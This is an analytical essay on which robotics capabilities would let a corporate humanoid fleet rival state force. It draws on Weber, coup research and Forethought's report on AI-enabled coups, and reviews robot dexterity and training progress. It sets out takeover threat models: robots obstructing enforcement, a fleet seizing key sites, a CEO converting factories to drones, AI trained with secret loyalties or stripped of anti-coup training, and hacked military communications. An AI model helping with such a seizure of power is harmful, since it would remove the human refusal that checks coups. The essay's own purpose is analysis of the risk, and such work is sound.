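# Robotics capability thresholds that would make corporate fleets a rival to state force

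## What it would mean for a company's robots to rival the state

A general-purpose robot can do many kinds of physical work. Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are building such robots for factories, warehouses and homes, and some of them plan to make and run very large numbers. A company with enough capable robots could send them into any building a person can enter to lift, carry, block or break things. Police forces and armies similarly depend on large numbers of people who follow orders, which raises the question of how capable a corporate fleet would have to become before it could resist a government's forces.

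### The machines

Most of the discussion concerns humanoids, which are robots with arms, hands and an upright body, on legs or wheels, that work in places built for people. According to *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a humanoid typically has a light frame with about 20 to 30 degrees of freedom (independent ways its joints can move), electric motors, a battery of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, cameras, force sensors and one or more onboard computers. VerWey puts the cost at $50,000 to $500,000.

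In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements directly from a distance. Many developers want to replace that person with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the boxes on the shelf" and outputs movements. The two kinds of control can look alike on video, but if every robot needs its own operator, a company can run only as many robots as it has operators.

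According to VerWey, humanoid robots in February 2026 could finish half marathons and dance at festivals, but they struggled to get down a street on their own, could not manage tasks that require dexterity and rarely outperformed people in warehouses. Robots still did best at the single task they were designed for. The number of robots a company has is therefore a poor measure of its power when taken by itself. Amazon reports having a million robots in operation, but they don't make it a rival to the US Army, because they mostly move goods around warehouses that the company laid out for that purpose.

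### State force and the claim to a monopoly

State force means the police, the armed forces and the other bodies through which a government can compel obedience. The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), which defines the modern state as a community of people that, within a given territory, successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". Anyone else, such as a shopping centre's security guards, may use force only as far as the state permits.

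A company whose robots stack boxes is not using force. The worry is that it could convert its civilian robots, or the factories that make them, to the use of force. Conversion would not give the company a right to violence, however strong its fleet. But Weber defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. If a government could not enforce its orders on the company's premises, its claim would have failed there in practice.

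Weber also argued that ruling requires a staff that obeys, out of self-interest as well as belief, and control of the material goods needed for violence. He described the rise of the modern state as a long expropriation, in which monarchs took the means of war and administration from private holders. A large convertible fleet would put some of those means back in private hands. A robot soldier would also be both staff and equipment, which is the basis for the argument that robots could remove a ruler's need for human followers.

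People who quote Weber's definition of the state often omit his caveat that force is neither the state's normal nor its only means. Governments mostly get their way through courts, taxes, licences and banks, and companies are unusually exposed to all of these. A court can freeze a company's accounts and imprison its managers. A government would therefore have many other options to try before using force against a company.

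### Who has raised the worry

The best-known public remark on the subject came from Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, on a call with investors on 22 October 2025. Asked what stood in the way of bringing Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, to market, he ended his answer by discussing his own voting power. He wondered whether shareholders could oust him after he built "this enormous robot army". According to AlphaStreet's transcript, he then asked, "do I have at least a strong influence over that robot army, not control", and said he did not feel comfortable building it without that influence.

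Musk made the remark during a dispute over his pay. Tesla's shareholders were to vote on 6 November on a package for him, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that one of the package's targets was for Tesla to sell a million robots. Later in the call, Musk said he wanted enough votes to have a strong influence but not so many that nobody could fire him if he went insane, and he put the right share in the mid-20 per cent range. He complained about the firms that advise index funds how to vote. Electrek (2025), a news site that covers electric vehicles, treated the remark in a same-day article as an accidental admission that Musk wanted to control a robot army, which he tried to soften mid-thought.

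In context, Musk probably used "army" loosely to mean a large number of robot workers, and nothing in his answer points to a plan to use them against anyone. Still, he assumed that whoever has influence over the company has influence over the fleet, and he expected the fleet to be big enough for this to be his main concern. Shareholder votes are an odd way to decide who commands a fleet that might one day matter to public order.

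Six months earlier, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, had made a more developed argument. It warns that AI more capable than top human experts could let one person or a very small group seize control of a state, even an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. In their account, a coup could rely on AI systems that armies and governments adopt, on loyalties secretly built into those systems, or on exclusive access to AI that excels at weapons design, strategy or hacking. None of these routes centres on a commercial fleet of humanoids, so the argument applies only partly to corporate robots.

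### Three levels of rivalry

"Rivalling the state" can mean anything from obstructing a bailiff to winning a civil war. To distinguish these meanings, suppose one company owns 100,000 general-purpose humanoids and the factory that makes them. Musk told the same investors that Tesla was planning a production line for a million Optimus robots a year. At that rate, the line would build this fleet in about five weeks.

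The lowest level of rivalry is making it slow or expensive for the state to enforce an order against the company. If a court ordered the company's main plant to close, for example, officials might arrive with a few dozen police officers and find lorries parked across the access road, welded gates and several thousand robots standing shoulder to shoulder in the corridors, while other robots carried the servers out at the back. The robots would not hit anyone, but the officers would have to cut, drag or switch them off one by one, and a job that should have taken a morning would take a week. The robots would need very little skill for this, as long as they were heavy and numerous and did not move when ordered to.

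The middle level is seizing key sites. The company takes and briefly holds the places from which people govern the country, while other forces stand aside. For example, a few thousand robots might enter the parliament, the defence ministry, the state broadcaster and the main telephone exchange overnight. By dawn the company's chosen leader is on television, and the army's commanders are still in their barracks, unsure who is in charge and reluctant to fire first. Forethought notes that some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion is usually several hundred to a thousand soldiers, so the example fleet would have more than enough robots. It would struggle more to move through unfamiliar buildings against resistance and, above all, to persuade everyone else to wait.

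The highest level is sustained fighting, which means holding out against, or beating, police and armed forces for weeks or longer. An army that had decided to act would cut the plant's power, jam the fleet's radio links and shell its depots. The factory would also be an easy target, because it is large and its location is known. Robots would break down, run out of charge and get hit. If the fleet lost 2 per cent of its working robots a day and could neither repair nor replace them, about 55,000 of the 100,000 would be left after a month. At 5 per cent a day, about 21,000 would be left. Both rates are made up to show how quickly losses compound. The robots would also have to use weapons well against trained soldiers.

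A fleet could succeed at one of these levels and fail at the next, because the state brings much more of its strength to bear at each one. In the corridor, the company faces a few dozen officers and benefits from their reluctance to hurt anyone or wreck valuable property. On the night of the coup, it benefits from the army's hesitation. In a war it has neither advantage. Each level also demands more endurance. Robots that can stand in a doorway for a day on one charge and a simple instruction may be useless on the third day of a siege, when someone has to bring them batteries and replacement parts.

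Defeating a lower level of state force can also provoke a higher one. A company that overpowers the police gives the government a reason to send the army, which the company may be unable to resist.

### Thresholds and milestones

A capability threshold is a testable level of ability above which a fleet could do something relevant to force that it could not do before. The idea comes from AI safety, where developers commit in advance to precautions that apply once a model reaches a certain ability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in the safety frameworks of leading AI developers. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six future abilities that might warrant advance preparation and commitments.

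A good threshold has to be testable. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says experts should be able to agree, from the results, on whether the measured ability exceeds the threshold. "Good with its hands" is too vague to meet this standard, but "completes 95 of 100 household and workshop tasks chosen by an outsider, in buildings it has never seen" meets it, though people could argue about the number.

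The same paper also calls for a justification of why the ability makes the threat more likely. For robots, this means tying the threshold to a specific job, such as getting through a locked building or staying in it for three days. Finally, crossing the threshold should change what the fleet can do. A battery that lasts five hours instead of four is an improvement, but if a person still has to plug the robots in, the fleet stops soon after the people leave. Robots that can plug themselves in don't have that limit.

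A milestone from the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing meets only the first of these conditions. On 26 August a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. The test is very clear because a stopwatch settles it. But the winner and several other runners then crashed into a padded barrier, and according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026), staff sprayed some of the fallen machines with fire extinguishers and carried almost all of the runners off on stretchers.

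In its first record run, Tiangong Ultra stood still for almost a second after the start, apparently because it had not registered the signal. AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026) quotes the sports scientist Parunchaya Jamkrajang on what was missing: changing direction, or deciding mid-run to slow down to avoid hitting something. A robot that chases people or storms a building needs those abilities much more than it needs top speed. Cars have been faster than sprinters for more than a century, so a fleet that can run at 42 kilometres an hour in a straight line gives a company little that it could not already buy.

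The run still has some value as evidence. At the first games, in 2025, the winner of the 400 metres took 88 seconds, averaging about 4.5 metres per second. Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, adds that people remotely controlled much of what the robots did there. A year later Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.6 metres per second in a shorter race. Motors and balance are clearly improving fast. But roboticists point out, according to Popa, that running fast on a known course is far easier for a machine than folding laundry. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told AP that the measure of true progress would be humanoids working autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories.

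Five candidates do better than the sprint on all three conditions:

- General-purpose dexterity: the robots can do most manual tasks an ordinary adult can do, in places where nobody has trained them.
- Work without remote operators: the robots need a person's help so rarely that the number of available helpers no longer limits the size of the fleet.
- Work under jamming: the robots carry on with a task when someone drowns out their control links and satellite positioning with stronger radio signals.
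- Self-charging and self-repair: the fleet keeps most of its robots in working order for weeks without human technicians.
- Mass manufacture: the company can build robots in numbers that count against a police force or an army, and can replace them about as fast as it loses them.

Companies have ordinary business reasons to pursue most of this list. On the October 2025 call, Musk said other robot makers lacked three things: a truly dexterous hand, AI that can cope with the real world, and the means to manufacture at scale. He added that a few hundred robots would not be relevant. He was talking about sales, but a fleet that could trouble a government would need the same three things. Resistance to jamming is the exception. A warehouse robot has to cope with a patchy wireless signal, but few customers will pay extra for one that keeps working while an army tries to jam it.

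## The argument that robots could replace the people a seizure of power needs

Weber's rulers needed a staff that obeyed them, and until now a staff has meant people. Forethought builds its warning about coups on that dependence. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through any society, and AI and robots could end the reliance. Forethought mostly has presidents, generals and the army's own machines in mind, but it also describes how a company might build up force itself. Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

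1. Taking or holding power by force has always required many people to cooperate.
2. Those people can refuse, or tell someone what is going on.
3. Sufficiently capable machines could do the same work without refusing or talking.
4. A company could own such machines.
5. It could convert civilian factories and robots to the use of force quickly.
6. A company could therefore acquire a force of its own with the consent of very few people.

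### How few soldiers a coup can start with

The claim that seizing power by force takes many people seems to clash with Forethought's own examples. A footnote citing political scientist Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) lists three coups: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in 1963, 60 removed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. If 10 were enough in Ghana, a company with 100,000 robots would seem to have far more than it needs to take over a country.

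The Dahomey case is sound: 60 paratroopers removed Soglo that December. The other two look different in reports from the time.

The Gabon coup of February 1964 lasted about two days. The rebels seized the capital's key sites but lost power when a stronger force refused to accept the result. According to the news digest *Gabon Coup Reversed* (1964), they seized President M'Ba on 17 February and had him announce his resignation on the radio. Time's *Gabon, West Germany* adds that by the time the capital woke up they held the airport, the post office, the radio station and the government buildings. France had a defence treaty with Gabon, and several hundred French troops soon arrived, many of them through an airport whose runway the rebels had neglected to block. The troops took the rebels' camp in five hours, killing at least 18 Gabonese soldiers, and M'Ba was president again on 20 February.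 Marshall's *Conflict Trends in Africa* lists the coup as a failure.

In Ghana the number is roughly right but misleading, because the coup succeeded only after a garrison joined the men who started it. *People power — Mark II — for Ghana*, a January 1982 dispatch by Meredith and Duodu, describes how eight former soldiers, dismissed for bad behaviour, seized three armoured cars and drove around a large barracks outside Accra calling for support. At first hardly anyone responded, and the men shot dead an officer who argued with them. The barracks joined them only hours later, when word spread that Jerry Rawlings was behind the coup. Rawlings was a former air force officer who had led an earlier coup in 1979 and had many friends in the army. Troops then took the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station, and the government collapsed without a fight.

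A coup can start with very few people, but many others have to stand aside or join in. The first premise holds in that form, but it gives less support to the rest of the argument, because a robot could replace a soldier who storms the radio station but not a colonel elsewhere who hears the broadcast and decides not to intervene.

### What the other soldiers expect

The political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game in *Seizing Power*, which draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. In a coordination game, each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. Few soldiers want to fight their own comrades, and nobody wants to be on the losing side, so each tries to work out who will win.

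A hypothetical calculation shows how little loyalty may matter. Suppose the colonel thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. Let L be his loss if he ends up on the losing side (his career, perhaps his life), and g the burden on his conscience if he goes along with a coup he dislikes, whoever wins. His expected loss is pL if he opposes the coup and (1 − p)L + g if he goes along, so he goes along when p is greater than 1/2 + g/(2L). If g is a tenth of L, he needs only to think the coup has a better than 55 per cent chance of success. Plotters can therefore gain more by convincing him that the coup will succeed than by changing his politics.

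In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, one of the three researchers behind Forethought's report, describes how plotters convince others that a coup has already succeeded. They seize a broadcaster and announce that the old government has fallen and that senior generals support them. They occupy well-known buildings to make the announcement believable. If nobody objects, people take the silence as further evidence that it is true. Another method is to call the top commanders together, tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed, and wait. Australian Outlook's review of Singh's book says that he calls this "making a fact", and reports that he found a high correlation between the plotters' rank and their success. A general can call such a meeting and plausibly claim to have the army behind him.

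A company would probably find it harder to make a fact with robots than rebel soldiers would with tanks. Suppose 5,000 humanoids from the example fleet surround the defence ministry at night. If the colonel saw tanks there, he would infer that at least one armoured unit had joined the coup and that others might follow. Seeing the humanoids, he would learn only that the company has many robots, which he already knew, and nothing about what the other brigades will do. He would also have less reason to hold back, since he could fire at a robot without killing a comrade.

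The colonel might be more willing to resist if he fears for his own future. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coups fail more often against rulers who keep presidential guards or militarised police alongside the army, mainly because some soldiers have a reason to resist, not because the separate forces struggle to coordinate. In her sixteen case studies, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the reason was often that a force expected the new rulers to demote or disband it. An entire army might expect that from the owner of a robot factory. Suppose the colonel thinks robots will take his job even if he goes along, and that this would cost him half of L. The chance of success he needs to see then rises from 55 to 73 per cent.

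The precedents for private forces are not encouraging for the company. Warrior Maven's *In 1977 80 Mercenaries Nearly Took Over Benin* describes mercenaries who planned to fly in and seize the country. They counted on a local parachute battalion, which had taken part in an earlier coup attempt, to join them if the first phase went well. So even a force with its own guns and plane was relying on insiders. When Davidson's interviewer asked about mercenary coups, the nearest example either of them could offer was Yevgeny Prigozhin, who started marching on Moscow and then gave up.

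*#Reviewing Seizing Power*, The Strategy Bridge's review of Singh's book, objects that he puts too much weight on controlling information, because in Turkey in 2016 soldiers took over broadcasting and the coup still failed. In the preface to the 2016 edition of his handbook *Coup d'État*, Edward Luttwak writes that plotters now gain little by seizing "the radio station", because even a very small country may have a dozen. Neither point helps the company much, since if anything it would have more channels to take over and less certainty that doing so would work.

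The company has better options than posting robots outside a ministry. It could use them to obstruct troops instead of persuading them, for instance by blocking the gates of the nearest barracks with lorries. That might gain a few hours, though armoured vehicles could push through. The company could also work with a general, who would supply the rank and the contacts while the company supplied thousands of robots for jobs that his own troops might refuse. This seems the most plausible way for a corporate fleet to help seize key sites, but the company would only be a partner in the general's coup.

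Forethought describes a third possibility, which relies more on software than on robots and would not require humanoids. Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else could break into military communications and make a coup's success look inevitable. If officers all took strategic advice from the same AI system, whoever controlled it could use it to advise them all at once to accept the coup.

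If the bluff fails, the company could face a civil war, the kind of sustained fighting its fleet would be worst equipped for. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin's book finds that coup attempts are more likely to turn into full civil wars in countries with several security forces. A corporate fleet would add another armed body outside the military's command.

### Refusing and talking

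People sometimes refuse to cooperate. Forethought's examples include soldiers who would not help with coups and the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. People can also reveal a plot, but a warning helps only if the person who receives it acts on it. Before the 1981 coup, someone warned Ghana's president, Hilla Limann, that plotters planned to strike on 30 December, the night of a dance at the barracks. According to Meredith and Duodu, he also had a fairly good idea who they were. He made no special preparations and attended the dance as guest of honour.

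A company's staff would be in a good position to do both. Davidson told AXRP that if an AI developer asked its employees to keep quiet about a coup, the request would backfire. The example fleet would also depend on people who might refuse at the critical moment. A remote operator who sees through a robot's cameras that it is barricading a parliament can stop controlling it. A technician can refuse to repair a broken robot, and an engineer can refuse to release a software update.

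Most of the capability thresholds can be understood as removing the need for one of these groups. Robots that work without remote operators take away the operators' chance to refuse, and robots that repair each other take away the technicians' chance. Robots with enough dexterity could also replace the assembly workers. How far the third premise holds for a fleet therefore depends on how many people are still needed to keep it running on an ordinary day. A company that needs 5,000 technicians for this still has to persuade them to cooperate.

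Robots might also refuse to help seize power, and Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law and not to assist coups. But a company that writes its own robots' software can leave that training out, or undo it later, if the few people with access agree.

A company's position here differs from that of a president or a general. Much of Forethought's worry about executives concerns secret loyalties, meaning AI that the armed forces buy and deploy without knowing that it serves its maker. Davidson thinks this would be hard to achieve because an army's machines would run on hundreds of different AI systems, and military buyers already look for foreign sabotage. An executive might also fear that an AI trained to deceive everyone else was deceiving him. A company that keeps its own fleet doesn't have to hide the fleet's loyalty from a buyer, since everyone expects it to obey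 its owner. But the fleet has no place in the chain of command, so it lacks the authority that would lead other soldiers to follow it.

### Why arms makers have not tried it

Companies have long owned deadly machines. An aircraft maker may have dozens of finished fighters in its hangars, but Davidson knows of no arms maker that has used its products to stage a coup. He gives two reasons. The first is that weapons need soldiers to operate them, and the armed forces train those soldiers, who are strongly committed to the law. The second is that governments buy from several suppliers, which would all have to collude.

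Autonomous robots would remove the first obstacle. The second would remain as long as there were several large robot makers, because a government facing one hostile fleet could hire or requisition the others. Forethought expects the number of leading AI developers to shrink as costs rise and as the leader uses AI to speed up its own research. The number of robot makers might shrink too, but a company that leads in software would not necessarily have the factories, and its rivals would still have their existing robots after a better model came out.

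The closest corporate precedent Davidson mentions is the "banana republic", in which a rich American fruit company arranged a military coup in a much poorer country. He says such cases are rare, and he accepts that the lack of history makes the corporate version of his argument more speculative than the others.

### From a break-up order to an army

Forethought illustrates the conversion premise with a scenario. A company's AI systems automate AI research, then other mental work, then physical work. The company replaces all its employees, invents years' worth of technology in months, takes in trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots on a huge scale. The government, worried about monopoly power, tries to break it up. In response, the chief executive orders the robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones to "neutralise key military and government officials". He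 then declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

The general-purpose robots in this story work in a factory, and the drones do the fighting. The story therefore depends mostly on dexterity and mass manufacture, and hardly at all on how well a humanoid could fight in a street battle.

Singh's plotters have to persuade commanders to stand aside, but the drones let the chief executive remove them. That may not be enough, because commanders have deputies, and Gabon's rebels already held the president when the French landed. The scenario also ends when a new head of state is announced, and at that point Singh's plotters would still have to convince everyone else that the announcement was true.

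Forethought distinguishes this from a company that sets out to build an army secretly from the start, which it calls "riskier and less plausible". Building a serious military force today is slow and visible, and it involves many workers, any of whom might talk. Automation would remove the need for most of those workers, but a secret arms plant would still have no innocent explanation if inspectors found it. A company that dominates ordinary industry has a commercial reason for every factory and robot until it converts them to military use. It may not even have a plan to hide, because its chief executive might not think of using force until the break-up order arrives.

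Britain offers historical support for the premise, since its lead in the Industrial Revolution helped it conquer much of the world. Forethought points out that Britain's industrial power was spread over thousands of firms that relied on human workers, whereas a few executives might control an automated industrial base. This contrast explains fairly well why concentration matters, but it provides little evidence about speed. British industry strengthened the country's military over decades, while the chief executive in the scenario would have only until the government noticed.

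Forethought argues that governments would be slow to break up a monopoly. Antitrust cases and new legislation often take years. In the United States a monopoly is legal if the company does nothing anti-competitive, and a determined executive can hide assets in subsidiaries and lobby for delay. But the police wouldn't need an antitrust ruling to raid a factory that had started making armed drones, and could do so the same day.

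The company would therefore have to finish the conversion before the government reacts, and the scenario includes no estimate of how long it would take. General-purpose robots would help, since the company could give them new instructions instead of buying new machinery. But the drones would also need explosives or some other weapon, guidance software, and test flights. A robot that assembles gearboxes can probably learn to assemble drones, but the company would still have to obtain the parts, and suppliers may question an order for detonators from a maker of household robots.

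Short of a coup, a company could resist enforcement of a break-up order by filling its buildings with robots. The robots would need almost no conversion because they could do this with the abilities they use at work, and the chief executive wouldn't need any soldiers to change sides. The argument that robots could replace people is much more convincing for this kind of resistance than for a coup.

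### Staff, suppliers, shareholders and courts

A common-sense objection is that no chief executive acts alone. He relies on employees, suppliers can stop deliveries, and shareholders can fire him. Forethought answers the point about employees by supposing that the company replaces them all, but its answer on suppliers is weaker. A company that still buys chips, motors and electricity depends on people it doesn't employ, and its fleet will shrink if they stop selling.

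Shareholders can act as a check before a chief executive attempts to seize power, as Musk's complaint about his voting power suggests, but they are probably too slow to stop an attempt already under way. They can remove the chief executive at a meeting, but until then the robots will obey whoever holds the access codes. To intervene in time, a board would have to control those codes in advance.

Another objection is that robot factories are too large to hide. The best reply is that people can see a building without knowing what goes on inside it. A robot plant looks much the same the day before it is converted as it did a year earlier, which is why some proposals would put convertible factories under special oversight. Still, visibility helps the state more than the company, because officials can cut off a factory's electricity even if they can't detect a plan.

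The legal objection is more fundamental. A company owns its robots, land and bank balances because courts recognise that it does. By attacking the state, it would attack the system that makes these things its property. Someone planning to take over the state might not care, but they would have to get through a period when the old courts no longer protected the company and the new regime couldn't yet make anyone obey. Banks would stop the company's payments, and customers would cancel their orders.

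Davidson gives the example of one of Ghana's coups, in which soldiers took power but handed it back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were unwilling to cooperate. He thinks powerful AI could change this, because a regime might replace the people who won't work for it. That would take far more than a fleet of robots, since the company would have to run a whole country's power stations, ports and tax offices with hardly any willing staff.

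Davidson told AXRP that he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a couple of the necessary steps were each less likely than not. Two such steps with a 40 per cent chance each would give 16 per cent, which he treated as roughly the same range. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since either a president or a company might try. The estimate covers attempts by either, using any method, so the risk from companies with their own robots must be smaller, and nobody in the interview estimated it separately.

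### Outgrowing the state

Forethought also mentions a route to power without a coup. An AI company that kept its monopoly could use its revenue and automated workforce to produce a growing share of the country's output. If it kept growing faster than everyone else, it would eventually control most of the country's resources. It could buy them legally and become "the de facto government". Forethought leaves this path out of its main analysis and takes no position on how plausible it is.

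If a company produced 2 per cent of national output and grew by 50 per cent a year while the rest of the economy grew by 2 per cent, it would produce half of national output in about ten years. Both growth rates are hypothetical, and hardly any large company grows by 50 per cent a year for a decade.

This route avoids the objections about secrecy and soldiers, but wealth is not the same as force. A company that produced half of the country's output would still owe taxes on it, and a government with a loyal army could raise those taxes, split the company up or nationalise it. As long as the state could do these things, it would still meet Weber's definition.

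Whether a government could act against a robotics company might depend on what the company's robots were doing by then. Forethought warns that governments that live off taxes on AI companies may become less accountable to citizens, much as oil states do. They might also become reluctant to confront the companies that pay. If one firm's robots ran the hospitals, unloaded the ships and maintained the army's vehicles, a minister who wanted to seize the firm would first have to consider who else could do that work. The company could resist by switching the robots off, without converting any of them for military use.

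## Dexterity in unfamiliar places

Most of the ambitious uses of a corporate fleet depend on robots being dexterous, including in unfamiliar places. Robots hardly need hands to block a corridor, but they need them to open every door and drawer when searching a ministry. The robots in Forethought's scenario also need them to switch from ordinary factory work to assembling drones.

Completing 95 of an outsider's 100 tasks without help would settle the breadth and success rate of a robot's general-purpose dexterity. For a full test, someone also has to fix three other things:

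- Speed: the robot takes no more than twice as long as a person.
- Length: some of the tasks take a person an hour or more.
- Novelty: the developer doesn't see the tasks in advance, the objects as well as the buildings are new to the robot, and it gets a spoken instruction or at most one demonstration.

A robot that managed 90 tasks at a third of human speed would worry a government almost as much. But a robot has to meet all five requirements at once, because a developer can nearly always improve one figure by relaxing another. For example, a robot can get very good at folding boxes if it only ever folds one kind.

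### Sprints and rehearsed jobs

More than 2,000 humanoids competed at the Beijing games where Tiangong Ultra beat Usain Bolt's time, according to AP. They did much worse at practical work, and Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reported that they struggled to hammer nails. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that dancing is comparatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all react differently when a robot picks them up, and engineers have no general way to model these reactions.

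Skill at one rehearsed job is closer to dexterity, and robots have become very good at such jobs. In April 2026 the start-up Generalist announced GEN-1, a model that averaged 99 per cent success at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones, with about an hour of robot data for each job. Its previous model had averaged 64 per cent. GEN-1 also packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without anyone stepping in, and folded a box in about 12 seconds, where earlier models took 34. That may be enough for a factory owner, but the robot had practised each job, and some other tasks Generalist tried did not reach 99 per cent.

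Robots already at work also depend on rehearsal. In May 2026 Understanding AI's reporter watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot fetch boxes in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took around 40 seconds to move each box from the shelf to a chute, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. Galbot had to spend five minutes training the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse stocked. That is manageable in a warehouse, but almost every object would be new to a robot entering an unfamiliar building.

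### How developers train a robot model

A vision-language-action model acquires its skills in stages. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, describe a small, deliberately simple example, built mainly at Microsoft Research Asia. The usual sequence is:

1. People record demonstrations. An operator typically works the robot through a second set of arms or a virtual-reality headset and repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, as the roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, explains. The recording pairs camera images with the robot's movements at each moment.
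2. The developers take a vision-language model, which is a network already trained on images and text. It can connect the word "teapot" with the look of a teapot, so the robot training doesn't have to start from there.
3. In pretraining, they add a part that outputs movements and train the network on many tasks and many kinds of robot. Liang and colleagues used 9,844 hours of robot demonstrations, about 70 per cent of them simulated, and smaller amounts of material derived from photographs and videos of human hands. The training took about six days on 32 Nvidia chips.
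4. In fine-tuning, they continue training on demonstrations of particular jobs by the particular robot that will do them. For a two-armed robot that moves objects and pours drinks, they had 64 hours of recordings. For a pair of jointed hands that picks up playing cards, they had just over one.

Pretraining and fine-tuning use the same basic exercise. Let a be a short stretch of recorded movement (30 successive actions in CogACT2), n random noise and t a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the camera images, the instruction and the mixture (1 − t)a + tn, and must estimate a. Training slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, after each error. When the robot is working, there is no recording, so the network starts from pure noise and turns it into a movement in ten passes, which together take about a tenth of a second.

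The noise helps because there is often more than one good movement. If half the demonstrators reached round a cup to the left and half to the right, a network that learned the average would knock the cup over. Starting from noise allows the network to produce either the left or the right movement.

In the playing-card test, the pretrained model succeeded 60 per cent of the time, and the same network without pretraining never succeeded. But *Introducing S1*, an August 2026 announcement from Skild AI, another maker of robot models, cites research in which networks without pretraining matched pretrained ones once they had enough demonstrations of the task. Pretraining therefore seems mainly to reduce the practice a robot needs for each new job.

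Developers are also trying to avoid the expense of teleoperation, which ties up a robot and an operator for every hour recorded. Generalist pretrained GEN-1 on half a million hours of data recorded by wearable devices on people doing everyday activities, with no robot involved. Skild AI combines teleoperation, hand-held grippers, video from head-mounted cameras and simulation. Head-mounted video is the cheapest of these to collect in bulk, but it records human hands, whose movements are the least like the robot's.

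### Learning from one demonstration

Fine-tuning takes hours of recordings and then a training run. In the summer of 2026, two companies showed that a model could learn a new task without either, from a single demonstration placed in its input, roughly as a chatbot can follow an example in a prompt. The weights don't change, so the robot loses the skill once the demonstration is removed from the input.

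Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports results on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, working a zip or taking money out of a wallet. After one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, the robot succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Training it on five minutes of data, with ten weight updates, raised this to 83 per cent.

GEN-1.5 could also improvise. Its trainers showed it how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, and when they gave it a banana instead, it swept with that. When they gave it a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, which none of the demonstrations had included. A robot in an unfamiliar building would need to improvise like this often.

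Skild AI's S1 is prompted with a video of a person doing the task. It has handled tasks of up to ten minutes that were not in its training data, including potting a plant and cooking a pancake. The robot began potting the plant 11 minutes after filming of the demonstration started. Skild AI also trained two models on the same 100,000 hours of data, identical except that one was prompted with a video and the other with a written instruction. On unseen tasks, the video-prompted model scored 66 per cent and the text-prompted model scored 9 per cent.

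The 66 per cent is the average success rate for individual steps, not whole tasks. When the robot failed a step, a person fixed the problem so that it could attempt the next one. Without help, a robot with a 66 per cent chance of success at each step would finish a ten-step task 1.6 per cent of the time. The true rate is probably higher, since failures tend to cluster in the harder tasks, but the share of whole tasks completed must be well below 66 per cent.

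Training on many demonstrations still works better than learning from one, when there is time to collect them. The model that took written instructions needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match S1's result with one, and with 2,000 it reached 86 per cent. Collecting 2,000 demonstrations is little work for a company with 100,000 robots, because it trains one model and copies it to the whole fleet. One-shot learning becomes valuable when the job differs from building to building and nobody could have rehearsed it.

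### Household tasks as a test

Holson was disappointed that the first Beijing games had featured so much boxing. In September 2025 he proposed 15 household tasks that he thought would force roboticists to invent new techniques. They included going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich, using a key, peeling an orange and washing a greasy pan. Entrants had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working on its own. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken.

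He expected the hardest tasks to remain unsolved for a year or more. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) described solutions to most of them. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that playing chess is easier for machines than picking up the pieces.) For most tasks, the company, which develops robot models, had fine-tuned its latest model on less than nine hours of data. Understanding AI counts 10 completed tasks, and Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* counts 11. The counts probably differ because the robot peeled an orange with a tool that the rules did not allow.

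The robot succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average. It took between four and ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, according to Understanding AI. Physical Intelligence says it did not try to maximise the success rate, and GEN-1 suggests that more work on each task would have raised it a lot. But the robot had practised every task, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether it could handle something new. Holson told Scientific American that it might not work with a different table, different lighting and a different sock. He reckoned that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times as much data.

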